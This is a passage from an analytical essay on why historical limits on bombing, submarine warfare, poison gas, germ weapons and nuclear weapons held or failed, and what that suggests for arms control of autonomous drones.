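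The accidental bombing of London on 24 August probably explains when the limits on bombing collapsed better than it explains why. British bombers were already so inaccurate that, in practice, they were bombing German cities indiscriminately. Without the accident, some other raid would probably have had the same result.

### Why submarines could not follow the rules

Russia proposed a ban on submarines at the Hague conference of 1899, before their capabilities were clear. Many delegates thought submarines would serve only for coastal defence, and the conference voted the proposal down. Submarines therefore came under the existing law on merchant shipping, which states had written with surface warships in mind.

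Under that law, a warship could fire on an enemy warship without warning, but it had to stop a merchant ship and search it for contraband. It could then seize the ship or, in some circumstances, sink it after getting the crew to safety. A cruiser could do all this, but it was harder for a submarine, which depended on staying hidden, was very easy to damage on the surface, and had no room for another ship's crew.

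Britain made the rules even harder to follow. In 1913 it began arming merchant ships, and Winston Churchill, then in charge of the navy, assured Parliament that the guns were purely defensive and the ships were not allowed to fight warships. But the captains' instructions let them treat any approaching submarine as hostile and told them to ram submarines on the surface. A German commander who surfaced to give a warning risked being shot at or rammed by the ship he was warning.

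German submarines mostly obeyed the rules at the start of the First World War. In November 1914 Britain declared the whole North Sea a military area, in effect a blockade. Germany replied in February 1915 that it would sink merchant ships around the British Isles without warning. The United States proposed that both sides use submarines against merchant ships only to stop and search them. Germany accepted, but Britain refused, partly because it argued that submarines could not really comply. On 7 May 1915 a German submarine sank the liner *Lusitania*, killing more than 1,000 people, 128 of them American.

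After further American protests, Germany ordered its commanders in August 1915 to stop sinking passenger ships without warning. Periods of attack and restraint followed until January 1917, when Germany declared unrestricted submarine warfare in the hope of breaking the stalemate. The United States entered the war in April. Since Britain had rejected the mutual bargain, Germany had presumably held back for fear of bringing the United States into the war, and that fear no longer restrained the German government once it was desperate enough.

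At the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, Britain proposed banning the submarine. France and others objected that the problem was how navies used it. The resulting treaty again required submarines to warn merchant ships and protect their crews, but it never took effect. A 1930 treaty and a 1936 protocol repeated the requirement, but submarines still had to surface to comply, which left them vulnerable to attack.

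The British had tried before to shape the rules of naval warfare to their advantage. In 1907 Ottley, a naval officer on the British delegation, suggested forbidding torpedo attacks at night, supposedly to prevent accidents. Keefer found that Ottley also noted that Britain had more submarines than Germany, and that submarines, unlike torpedo boats, could attack effectively by day. Even so, Ottley doubted that an admiral could fully trust "a mere paper assurance from an enemy".

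On 3 September 1939 Hitler ordered German submarines to follow the rules on submarine warfare. Britain again armed its merchant ships, and even unarmed ones could now report a submarine's position by radio, which made them scouts for the navy. Within weeks Germany allowed attacks without warning on ships that used their radios when stopped and on ships sailing unlit near Britain. It still barred attacks on passenger ships, but all sides abandoned the limits as the war went on.

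Hours after the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, the US Navy ordered unrestricted air and submarine warfare against Japan. In 1915 the American government had protested that submarines could not attack merchant shipping without disregarding "rules of fairness, reason, justice, and humanity". Japan was an island empire that depended on shipping, and the United States had submarines that could attack its ships. The 1941 order was not a response to any Japanese breach of the submarine rules or to the loss of a crew.

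### Limiting use and banning the weapon

Scharre and Lamberth contrast these failures with poison gas, which the same powers kept in storage through the Second World War. They draw on Thomas Schelling, an American economist who studied how enemies can cooperate without talking. Schelling argued that rivals tend to settle on simple, conspicuous limits. "No gas" is such a limit, but "some gas" raises questions about how much, where and against whom, as the rules on bombing did. A government could also keep its gas under central control, while young officers took bombs and torpedoes out every day and had to interpret the rules themselves.

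A limit on use also has to be followed on every mission. Submarine crews risked their lives each time they surfaced to give a warning, and the enemy could increase that risk by arming more merchant ships. A rule that a person must approve every drone strike has a similar weakness wherever the enemy can jam the drone's communications link. A military that follows the rule then loses drones, or misses targets, that a less scrupulous one would not. Rules about targets may be easier to follow now than in 1940, because a military whose weapons can reliably distinguish a radar from a bus has less excuse for hitting the bus. But that depends on the weapons working as well in combat as they did in tests.

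A ban on bombers or submarines might not have lasted either. Russia proposed one in 1899, Britain in 1922 and the United States in 1932, and each time other states refused. States accepted limits on use because these let them keep the weapon. Comparing bans that held with limits that broke therefore partly means comparing weapons that states could do without with weapons they needed. Scharre and Lamberth object that the bombing of civilians was largely ineffective as well as hated, so military value can't explain why it escaped control. That is true of terror bombing, but the same aircraft could sink ships and support armies. Giving up bombers would have deprived a general of much of his air force, a far greater loss than giving up gas.

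### Whether failed rules are worth having

Percy and Renic think it is a mistake to judge early rules only by what happened in the next war. They argue that law accumulates, because states that have begun to regulate a weapon rarely stop altogether, and later negotiators build on the work of earlier ones, as they did with bullets.

Percy and Renic trace the influence of the Hague rules on bombing. When France first bombed German factories on a large scale in 1915, it felt obliged to explain that they were making poison gas. The League of Nations cited the unratified 1923 rules when it condemned the bombing of Spain and China in the 1930s. In 1963 a Tokyo court considering the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki treated the same rules as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty. In 1977 states agreed binding rules on attacking targets on land from the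 air, in the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. The ICRC, the Red Cross body that promotes the laws of war, says that large parts of the 1923 rules now count as customary law.

This is convincing as legal history, but it is harder to know how much the early rules changed what air forces did. At most, they contributed to the months of caution between Britain and Germany in 1939 and 1940. Fear of retaliation is a better explanation, because Germany showed no such caution over Warsaw. Percy and Renic themselves write that for most of the century the regulation of bombing fell "tragically short of its goals".

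The 1977 rules may have restrained some air forces, but more accurate bombs also made it easier to spare civilians. Nobody can say whether states would have written much the same law without the 1923 draft rules. Early rules can also make bombing easier to justify. Germany used the 1907 wording to defend its attack on Warsaw, and the 1923 draft would have allowed bombing near the front that killed many civilians.

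Percy and Renic apply their argument to autonomous weapons. They accept that the campaign for a pre-emptive ban appears to have failed, but expect its work on definitions and human control to be useful if the weapons cause a visible disaster and opinion then changes. That could well happen, but 54 years passed between the 1923 draft and the 1977 protocol. A forecast of what militaries will do with AI in the next decade should therefore give very little weight to a benefit that may take that long.

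## Chemical and biological weapons

The history of poison gas is the best support for Percy and Renic's view of early rules. The first ban on gas collapsed after sixteen years, but later negotiators revived it, and the great powers then fought the Second World War without gassing one another's armies. Most governments have since given up chemical and biological weapons. This precedent suggests more strongly than any other that states will hold back from a weapon they could use. But there have also been repeated gas attacks on people who could not retaliate, and the Soviet Union expanded its germ-weapons programme for years after signing a treaty that forbade it.

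### The 1899 declaration and its loophole

In 1899 the Hague delegates agreed not to use shells whose only purpose was to spread asphyxiating gas. No army had such a shell yet. In *Norms and Deterrence*, Price and Tannenwald argue that the delegates accepted the ban largely because they thought it unimportant. Like the balloon ban, the gas ban applied only in wars between states that had joined it.

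French soldiers threw tear gas grenades in August 1914, but the gas dispersed in the open air. Germany fired irritant shells at British troops that October and at Russian troops in January 1915, with no effect either time. On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German soldiers opened more than 5,700 canisters of chlorine and let the wind carry the gas towards the French and British lines. It killed or injured about 6,000 French troops and caused a panic that opened a gap in their line, but the Germans were too wary of their own gas to take advantage.

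Britain and France protested that the attack was illegal. Germany replied that the declaration covered only projectiles, and that this gas had come from canisters. The two earlier attacks, however, had used projectiles, and a separate Hague rule forbade poison in any form. Britain released chlorine at Loos a few months later, and both sides were soon firing gas shells.

Scharre and Lamberth think Germany acted partly from fear of falling behind. It knew about the French grenades, and American newspapers had wrongly reported that France had a poison gas shell. Similar rumours about AI weapons are likely.

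By the end of the First World War, armies had fired some 66 million gas shells. Gas had killed an estimated 90,000 people, less than 1 per cent of the war's dead.

### The 1925 Protocol

After the First World War, chemical companies in Britain and the United States wanted tariffs, and the armies' gas departments wanted to avoid being shut down, so their lobbyists exaggerated what gas could do in the next war. According to Price and Tannenwald, this backfired because opponents of gas made the same frightening claims to argue for a ban.

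At the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, a subcommittee of experts advised treating gas like any other weapon and restricting only its use against cities. Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, pushed through a ban on any first use instead. The other delegates went along partly because they thought they were only repeating the rule of 1899. The Washington treaty never took effect, but the Geneva Protocol of 1925 adopted its clause on gas and extended it to bacteriological weapons. Although the 1899 declaration had not prevented the use of gas in 1915, Price and Tannenwald doubt that governments would have agreed to either treaty without it.

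The Protocol banned only use. Governments could still make and store gas, and CSIS's *Do weapons prohibitions work?* notes that the Protocol led none of them to destroy their stocks. Britain, France and the Soviet Union also declared that it would no longer bind them if an enemy broke it. In effect, they promised not to use gas first and warned enemies in advance of retaliation, which restraint requires in a repeated game.

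The US Senate did not approve the Geneva Protocol until the 1970s. In the original debate, Senator David Reed had complained that it would make Americans blow up or bayonet their next enemies when they could have blinded them for an hour and disarmed them.

### Why the great powers kept their gas in storage

Britain, the United States, Germany and the Soviet Union all had large stocks of gas during the Second World War, but they did not use them against one another on the battlefield, except in a few isolated incidents in Poland that may have been accidents.

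The most familiar explanation is fear of retaliation in kind. Each side warned that it would retaliate, and both were able to. Germany also had nerve agents that the Allies lacked, but a chemical-industry executive told Hitler in 1943 that the Allies could probably make them too. If Hitler believed this, fear of retaliation in kind deterred him from using nerve agents as well.

Scharre and Lamberth add that gas was not very useful. In 1915 both sides were desperate to break a stalemate and didn't know what gas could do. By 1939 militaries had learned that it rarely killed soldiers who had masks. British plans for a German invasion reserved gas for ports the Germans had captured, where dockworkers would have no protection, because ordinary bombs would work better on the beaches. But low military value can't be the whole explanation. The threat of gas alone forces enemy soldiers to fight in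 masks, which make it harder to see, breathe and shoot, and Price and Tannenwald point out that armed forces often judged gas worth having.

The third explanation is a taboo. Richard Price, a political scientist at the University of British Columbia, wrote the standard book on it, *The Chemical Weapons Taboo*. He and Tannenwald ask why fear of retaliation would have prevented the use of gas when it did not prevent the bombing of cities or the sinking of merchant ships. They answer that years of treaties and public revulsion had already set gas apart, so governments would think hard before using it. The same revulsion kept armies from making gas a normal part of their training and planning, so they were not ready to use the large stocks they had.

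That question is a fair challenge to deterrence theory, but Schelling's point about simple limits partly answers it, regardless of how people felt about gas. The explanations are also compatible, since revulsion could have set the limit while fear of retaliation kept governments from crossing it. To judge how much the taboo restrains governments without that fear, one has to look at wars in which the victim could not retaliate.

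| War | Could the other side reply in kind? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Italy in Ethiopia, 1935–36 | No | Italy used gas |
| Japan in China, 1937–45 | No | Japan used gas in small amounts |
| Germany against Britain, the US and the Soviet Union | Yes | Neither side used gas in battle, apart from isolated incidents |
| United States against Japan, to 1945 | Hardly | The US considered gas but did not use it |
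| Egypt in Yemen, 1960s | No | Egypt used gas |
| United States in Vietnam | No | The US used tear gas but no lethal gas |
| Iraq against Iran, 1980s | Hardly, at least at first | Iraq used gas extensively |
| Syrian government against rebel areas, from 2013 | No | The government used gas repeatedly |

Since 1918, states have used lethal gas on a large scale almost entirely against people who could not retaliate with gas of their own. Fear of retaliation predicts this pattern very well. The Iran–Iraq war may be a partial exception, since Scharre and Lamberth write that both sides used gas, but Price and Tannenwald name only Iraq.

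American restraint in the Pacific is weaker evidence for a taboo against gas than Price and Tannenwald suggest. They think gas would have been enormously effective against Japanese troops in caves and tunnels, and that the United States had no retaliation to fear, so only the taboo prevented its use. But until May 1945, an American gas attack in the Pacific could have given Germany a reason to use gas in Europe, and Japan surrendered before the invasion for which American planners were considering gas. That leaves about three months of restraint to attribute to the taboo, and the same government dropped two atomic bombs at the end of that period.

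Vietnam is better evidence, because the United States fought there for years against an enemy that used tunnels and had no gas. Price and Tannenwald list Vietnam as a war without chemical weapons, while CSIS lists it as a war with them. They presumably disagree about whether tear gas and herbicides count, and American troops used a great deal of both. Even so, the United States showed some restraint on lethal gas without an obvious threat of retaliation.

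Price and Tannenwald argue that gas attacks on defenceless people happened because the taboo developed among states that considered themselves civilised and was weaker outside that group. Italy claimed that Ethiopia had not earned the rank of a civilised nation. In 1988 Iraq's foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, defended gas by telling Westerners, "You are living on a civilized continent." The explanation is persuasive as history, but it makes the theory harder to test, since the countries inside the group were also the ones best able to retaliate.

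The clearest sign of a taboo is the change in how governments talk about gas. Germany argued in 1915 that chlorine was no crueller than shellfire, and Reed made a similar argument in the Senate. Iraq admitted to using gas only in the last year of its war with Iran, and then said it supported the general rule against gas. After the large gas attack in Syria in August 2013, both sides denied responsibility, and Price (2013) concluded that the attack was reinforcing the taboo. In BackStory's *Segment from Rules of Engagement*, Price similarly says that earlier users' secrecy helped to mark gas as abnormal.

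A theory is hard to refute if both obedience and concealed violation count as evidence for the norm. Denials show that governments expect some penalty for using gas. But the Syrian government denied using gas and kept using it, which matters more for predicting what governments will do.

### The 1993 convention and its inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, which took effect in 1997, forbids its members to develop, make, hold or use chemical weapons. Members must declare and destroy any they have. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) sends inspectors to count the declared weapons and watch their destruction.

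Inspectors also visit civilian chemical plants, since many industrial chemicals have military uses. By 2013 members had declared more than 5,000 plants in 80 countries, and the OPCW had carried out over 5,000 inspections, about half of them at weapons sites. A member that suspects another of a violation can demand an inspection of any site at short notice, though none did in the convention's first 25 years.

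In July 2023 the United States destroyed the last munition in its declared chemical stockpile. The OPCW (2023) announced that it had verified the destruction of all 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons that its members had declared. The weapons had belonged to eight states, according to NACWC, India's authority for implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention. No other treaty has removed so much of a weapon that major powers once held. Only four countries remain outside the convention.

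The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention was only partly responsible for the destruction of stockpiles, because some owners had already stopped wanting the weapons. In 1985, Congress ordered the destruction of most of the American stockpile. The convention's inspections probably helped most by assuring each owner that the others were destroying their weapons too.

The 100 per cent figure also covers only what governments chose to declare. Syria joined the convention in 2013 under threat of American air strikes, shortly after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and gave up the stocks it declared. Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria* (2026) reports that in 2026 the OPCW and Syria's new authorities found chemical weapons that the Assad government had never declared. By September Syria had destroyed at least 42 aerial bombs, the first such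 destruction since 2014, according to Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026). Inspectors had doubted Syria's declaration for years, but these weapons were found only after the Assad government fell.

Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile of chemical weapons in 2017. The following March, someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in the English city of Salisbury with a nerve agent of a type developed in the Soviet Union. Britain blamed the Russian state, which denied it. A verification system designed to count tonnes of chemical agent can miss the small amount needed for a murder.

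### Tear gas in Ukraine

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets police use tear gas on rioters but forbids armies to use it as a method of warfare. One reason is that a soldier who sees a cloud of gas cannot quickly tell whether it is lethal, and may respond as if it were.

In 2024 two laboratories separately found the tear gas CS in a grenade and in soil from a Ukrainian trench, according to the OPCW (2024). The Moscow Times (2025) reported that the OPCW found CS again in grenades from three further incidents but did not say which side had used them. In November 2026 Ukraine sent OPCW members the results of its own investigation into an attack in September 2024. Meduza's *Ukrainian investigation finds Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops, AP reports* (2026) describes the investigation as the first to link the gas to Russia's military. The evidence included a video on a pro-Russian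 Telegram channel of a grenade falling on Ukrainian troops.

The OPCW has confirmed the tear gas in a 2024 attack, but the attribution to Russian troops comes from Ukraine. According to Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack*, the OPCW said that Ukraine's handling of evidence met its standards, and Russia's envoy called a Telegram post about the attack a fabrication. Russia denies using illegal munitions and accuses Ukraine of using them. Thirty-four countries and the European Union have nevertheless called on Russia to stop the alleged use, according to Dunya News' *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use* (2026).

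Ukraine counts more than 14,000 cases since 2022, and says that troops needed medical care in 3,000 of them. If even a fraction of these are genuine, a member of the convention has been breaking it routinely. (The United States has also accused Russia of using chloropicrin, a choking gas from the First World War, which Russia denies.)

The ban seems to be giving way partly because cheap drones have made tear gas, an old and weak weapon, more useful. Ukraine (2026) told the OPCW's executive council that Russian drones drop the gas to force soldiers out of shelters, and Western intelligence services have found that Russian troops then fire on them in the open. The French grenades of 1914 failed because the gas dispersed, but a small drone can drop one straight into a dugout. Fear of retaliation in kind is also less of a restraint here, because tear gas would add little to what Russian soldiers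 already face.

### Germ weapons and the Soviet programme

Japan spread plague in Chinese cities in the early 1940s, so CSIS is not quite right that nobody has used biological weapons in combat since the 1925 Protocol. But no state is known to have used them in a war on a large scale since 1945.

In November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and limit its research to defence. He asked for nothing in return. The renunciation was real, but the armed forces gave up little that they valued, because Nixon's advisers thought germ weapons too slow and unpredictable for the battlefield and the country already had nuclear weapons to deter attack. The advisers also worried that germ weapons might give poorer countries a cheap way to threaten the United States.

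The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It forbids members to develop, make or stockpile biological agents of types or in quantities that have no peaceful justification. It has no inspectors, but a member that suspects another of violating it can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union, like the other permanent members, had a veto.

The Soviet Union was one of the three official sponsors of the Biological Weapons Convention. Scharre and Lamberth write that it was building a second generation of biological weapons even as it signed, and that the programme continued into the 1990s. Much of the work went on inside Biopreparat, an organisation that supposedly produced civilian medicines and vaccines. By the higher estimates, the whole programme employed around 60,000 people at dozens of sites at its peak in the late 1980s.

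Other governments learned of the Soviet germ weapons program mainly through an accident and defectors. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat. American intelligence suspected a leak, but Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had helped persuade Nixon to give up germ weapons, found the meat story plausible. He changed his mind only after he visited the city in 1992 and mapped the victims' locations, finding that they had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

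The decisive evidence came in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. British and American experts visited several sites in 1991, but their hosts still denied that there was a weapons programme. President Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992, two decades after the treaty. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States, later wrote that he and his colleagues had never believed Nixon's announcement and had assumed the Americans were hiding their own programme. Because neither country was inspecting the other, the United States could not have proved them wrong.

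### Laboratories and software

A biological laboratory is hard to inspect because the same scientists and equipment can serve medicine or war. A government that wants a vaccine against a disease has to grow and study the organism that causes it. Defensive research is even closer to weapons work because it examines how an enemy might attack. A state also does not need a permanent stockpile that inspectors could count. Lawful and unlawful laboratories therefore differ largely in intention and quantity, and a host government can explain away most of what inspectors see.

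Strong inspection powers help, but they work slowly. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors had exceptional rights to search Iraq, yet they did not get it to admit until 1995 that it had run an offensive biological weapons programme. Members of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention spent years negotiating an inspection system. The United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that inspections would miss cheats and expose the secrets of drug companies and defence laboratories.

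Software for weapons presents the same problem. A film crew and an artillery unit can use the same code to make a drone follow a vehicle. An army that wants to defend itself against autonomous drones will need some to practise on. Inspectors who read the code may also learn how to defeat the weapon.

Software is in some ways easier to hide than biological weapons. The Soviet biological weapons program needed tens of thousands of workers and a network of buildings, and one mistake killed people in a large city. A software team can be small, and a fault in its code would not expose the work by infecting people nearby. Scharre and Lamberth suggest that states might one day monitor software continuously for changes or build limits into the hardware, but they treat both as methods that researchers have yet to develop.

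Yet an army that relies on autonomous weapons can't hide them for long. The Soviet programme stayed secret partly because nobody used its products in a war. Drones are useful only if an army flies them in large numbers, and some will come down on the enemy's side, where engineers can take them apart. The engineers may learn from the wreckage what a drone could do, but often not who or what chose the target. Tear gas is easier to prove because it leaves a residue that two laboratories can identify independently, but evidence from the trench near the front still took two years to lead to a published accusation.

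### What best explains each outcome

The 1899 ban failed because Germany needed to break a stalemate, did not know how little gas would achieve, and feared that France would use it first. Between 1939 and 1945, fear of retaliation was probably the main restraint on the use of gas. The taboo also gave both sides a clear line, and gas was not useful enough to tempt them to cross it. When victims could not retaliate, the taboo sometimes held, as it did for lethal gas in Vietnam, but governments that cared less about their reputation ignored it.

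States destroyed their chemical stockpiles because they had lost interest in them and could watch one another do the same. The United States gave up biological weapons because it had better weapons. The Soviet Union kept its biological weapons because it expected others to cheat and had little reason to think anyone would catch it cheating.

An army deciding today whether to let drones choose their own targets is more like the German army of 1915 than any army of 1939, because it does not know how well the weapons will work and suspects that its rivals are ahead. A ban could become as easy to keep as the one on gas if the drones prove disappointing. If they prove useful, the threat of retaliation in kind will restrain only those who expect to lose more from the enemy's drones than they gain from their own.

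## Nuclear weapons

Both sides of the argument about restraint can cite nuclear weapons. Chemists in Berlin discovered in December 1938 that uranium atoms could split, and the United States tested a bomb in July 1945, less than seven years later. But only nine states have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than President Kennedy feared in 1963, and nobody has used one in war since August 1945.

### What the scientists intended

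Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the bomb, to deter Germany. Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists in Britain, had made the case for deterrence in a 1940 memorandum. They argued that no shelter could protect people from such a bomb, so the best reply to a German one was the threat of another. They urged Britain to start work even if it never meant to attack with the weapon. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, considers the race reasonable given what people knew. Germany had begun early, and it spent more on its V-2 rockets than the United States did on the bomb.

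The German project never built a working reactor. In late 1944 Allied investigators found papers in Strasbourg showing how little the project had achieved. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, then left the Manhattan Project, apparently the only scientist to do so on moral grounds. He later wrote that others stayed because they were curious whether the bomb would work, hoped it would save American lives in the Pacific, or feared for their careers. Germany surrendered ten weeks before the first test. Albert Einstein, who had signed a letter urging President Roosevelt to act, said after the war that he would have done nothing if he had known the Germans would fail.

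Some scientists objected to using the bomb on Japan. In June 1945 a committee in Chicago under the physicist James Franck warned that a surprise attack would start an arms race, and proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island first. On 17 July Leo Szilard, who had thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and 69 colleagues petitioned President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had learned the full terms of surrender and refused them.

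Neither document changed the plan. An official committee had already recommended using the bomb when Franck's group reported. Four senior physicists, including Robert Oppenheimer, looked for a harmless demonstration that would make Japan surrender and reluctantly concluded that there wasn't one. The petition went through Secretary of State James Byrnes, who opposed it, and Ord writes that it never reached Truman. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, then dismissed many of the signatories.

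By this time the government had reasons for using the bomb that had nothing to do with Germany. It wanted to avoid invading Japan, to end the war before the Soviet Union joined it, and to impress the Soviets. Byrnes had also told Szilard that Congress would want to know what it had got for two billion dollars. The scientists had built the bomb, but they had no authority over it, and Roosevelt's science adviser had told them years earlier not even to discuss policy.

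Szilard probably had more influence when he could withhold information. Early in the war he persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish measurements showing that graphite would work in a reactor. German physicists had wrongly concluded from their own measurements that it would not, so they depended on heavy water, and the Allies repeatedly sabotaged their only supply. The effect of withholding Fermi's results is uncertain, because the Germans seem to have missed an accurate Soviet paper on graphite and might have missed Fermi's as well.

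### India's peaceful explosion

In May 1974 India set off what it called a peaceful nuclear explosive. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied, with heavy water from the United States, after India promised to use it only for peaceful purposes. The label was somewhat plausible at the time because American and Soviet engineers were also studying the use of nuclear explosions to dig canals and reach natural gas. But Raja Ramanna, who led the work, said in 1997 that the device had been a bomb, and India openly tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

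Sagan (1996), in *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?*, argues that lobbying by India's nuclear scientists and the domestic troubles of the prime minister, Indira Gandhi, explain the timing of India's test better than fear of China, which had tested its first bomb ten years earlier. If he is right, the suppliers would have had to predict Indian politics two decades ahead to know what India would do with the reactor. Studying India's promises or its enemies would not have been enough.

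### How many states have the bomb

After India's test, the US Central Intelligence Agency judged that ten more countries had the potential and incentives to develop nuclear weapons, according to Bunk, an American history website. Only South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea did.

An earlier and more famous warning was less accurate. Kennedy (1963), in *The President's News Conference*, feared that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, 15 or 20 by 1975, and possibly 25 at some point in the 1970s. Going by the test dates in Wellerstein's *Proliferation, Nuclear*, and counting Israel, which has never announced a test, there were six in 1970 and seven in 1975. SIPRI's *World nuclear forces* (2026) lists nine today: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel.

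Kennedy was arguing for a ban on nuclear tests, and his numbers described what might happen without one. They are often quoted as a failed forecast, which is a little unfair. That August the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to ban all tests except those underground. The treaty was less than he wanted and probably explains only a small part of the difference between his numbers and what happened, but when people act on a warning, the outcome should be better than the warning described.

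*When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* (Bleek, 2017) counts 31 countries that at least explored a nuclear weapons programme. Of these, 16 or 17 launched one (two published summaries of the paper differ), and ten, about a third of the 31, acquired deliverable weapons.

Not all of the other 21 countries showed restraint. Sweden gave up its plans largely by choice, but Taiwan and South Korea stopped under American pressure, and Germany and Japan stopped because they were defeated in the Second World War.

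Two statistical studies examined why some states seek or acquire nuclear weapons. Sonali Singh and Christopher Way (2004) treated exploring, pursuing and acquiring the bomb as separate steps. They found that states with lasting rivalries and frequent military disputes were more likely to take these steps, and states allied to a great power were less likely. Growing wealth raised the odds in poor countries but lowered them in rich ones. Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke (2007) separated starting a programme from possessing weapons. They found that security fears and technical ability explained which states started programmes, while security fears, economic capacity and domestic politics helped to explain which possessed weapons.

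Both studies find that threats are important, but only ten countries have ever acquired the bomb, so classifying one or two of them differently can change the results.

### How other states limit the spread

A security guarantee removes a motive for building a bomb. If the United States promises to defend Japan, and Japan believes it, a Japanese bomb adds little. Finland and Sweden sought this kind of protection after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, when they joined NATO, a nuclear-armed alliance, and did not start nuclear programmes of their own. DW (2026) describes how drastically nuclear policy has since changed in both countries, which had long supported disarmament.

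An ally's security guarantee can also work against restraint, because it protects a country while it builds nuclear weapons. Monteiro and Debs (2014), in *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation Appendix*, classify each potential nuclear state by the threat it faced, its strength relative to its enemies, and how well an ally protected it. They argue that a weak state without an ally may want the bomb most but risks being attacked before it can finish, while a well-protected state could finish more safely but has less reason to try. On their account, this explains why few states have had both the motive and the opportunity.

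The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, lets the five states that had tested a bomb before 1967 keep their weapons but requires them to pursue disarmament. The other members promise never to acquire any and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. The treaty has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). Inspections raise two quantities from the earlier worked example, the chance of catching a cheat and each country's confidence that its neighbours are refraining.

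It is harder to show that the NPT itself prevented many bombs. Jo and Gartzke found that members were less likely to start programmes, but did not find that the treaty had slowed the spread overall. The difference between members and non-members may partly reflect who chose to join, since countries that don't want nuclear weapons have the least to lose by joining. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

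Export controls make a bomb slower and more expensive to build. After India's test, the main exporters of nuclear equipment formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group and agreed on conditions for sales. Smugglers have evaded these controls. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, took centrifuge designs from a Dutch employer in the 1970s, used them for Pakistan's bomb, and later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

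Sanctions work best as a threat. The political scientist Nicholas Miller argues that American sanctions laws deterred countries that depended on American aid and trade from starting nuclear weapons programmes. They did much less to stop governments that had already started and accepted the economic harm. Most successes therefore go unnoticed, because the United States never had to impose the sanctions.

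Attacks can destroy nuclear equipment, but they also give a government a reason to hide what it rebuilds. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and Iraq then began a larger secret programme. Robison and colleagues compared countries and found that the risk of being attacked rises as a state gets closer to a bomb and drops sharply once it has one, so a threatened government could decide either to stop its programme or to speed it up.

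The bombing of Iran's nuclear programme reduced what the country can produce, but it also made the programme harder for outsiders to verify. Israeli and American attacks in June 2025 destroyed or badly damaged all but one of Iran's known uranium enrichment plants. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that inspectors have not returned to any of the bombed sites and that Iran has never let them into the remaining plant, at Isfahan. According to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026), Iran says that talks on monitoring cannot proceed while it faces military threats.

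### Two countries that gave weapons up

South Africa built six warheads and decided in 1989 to dismantle them. It is the only state that has made its own nuclear weapons and then given them all up. By then the weapons had lost most of their purpose, as Cuban troops were leaving Angola and the Soviet threat was fading. The white government was also preparing to negotiate an end to apartheid, and probably did not want to leave a bomb to its successors.

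Ukraine inherited a large arsenal when the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, but Moscow still controlled the launch codes. Ukraine would have needed time and money to make the warheads usable, and the United States and Russia pressed it to give them up. In 1994 it agreed, in return for economic help and a promise from Russia, Britain and the United States to respect its borders. Sagan thinks the NPT influenced the decision, because it had made new nuclear states look like outlaws, while earlier ones had gained prestige.

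Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of Ukraine in 2022. Unlike an alliance such as NATO, the 1994 promise did not oblige anyone to defend Ukraine. Nobody knows whether Ukraine could have kept a working arsenal or whether one would have deterred Russia. But a government deciding whether to trade a weapon, including an autonomous drone, for a written assurance will now think of Ukraine.

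### Nuclear arms control in 2026

The limits on who has nuclear weapons have held up better than the limits on the size of arsenals. New START, the last treaty capping American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired early in 2026. Arms Control Today's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) reports that President Trump turned down a Russian offer to keep observing its limits. His secretary of state, Marco Rubio, called instead for a "new era" of nuclear arms control that would include China. No negotiations had begun by December. On 19 November Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen and promised a "dialogue on reducing nuclear risks", although their countries have been in a formal dialogue of that kind since 2010.

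The NPT's five-yearly review conference also failed in May, the third in a row to end without an agreed document. Flatoff and Kimball (2026) report in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* that the United States insisted on a sentence saying Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran refused it and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its facilities. The negotiators had also removed a reference to keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons. The treaty remains in force, but its non-nuclear members have again seen little in return for agreeing not to acquire nuclear weapons.

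SIPRI estimates that the world has about 12,187 nuclear weapons, more than 2,000 of them on ballistic missiles at high alert. The total is still falling because the United States and Russia are dismantling old warheads, but all nine nuclear-armed states are modernising their arsenals.

### Why nobody has used one since 1945

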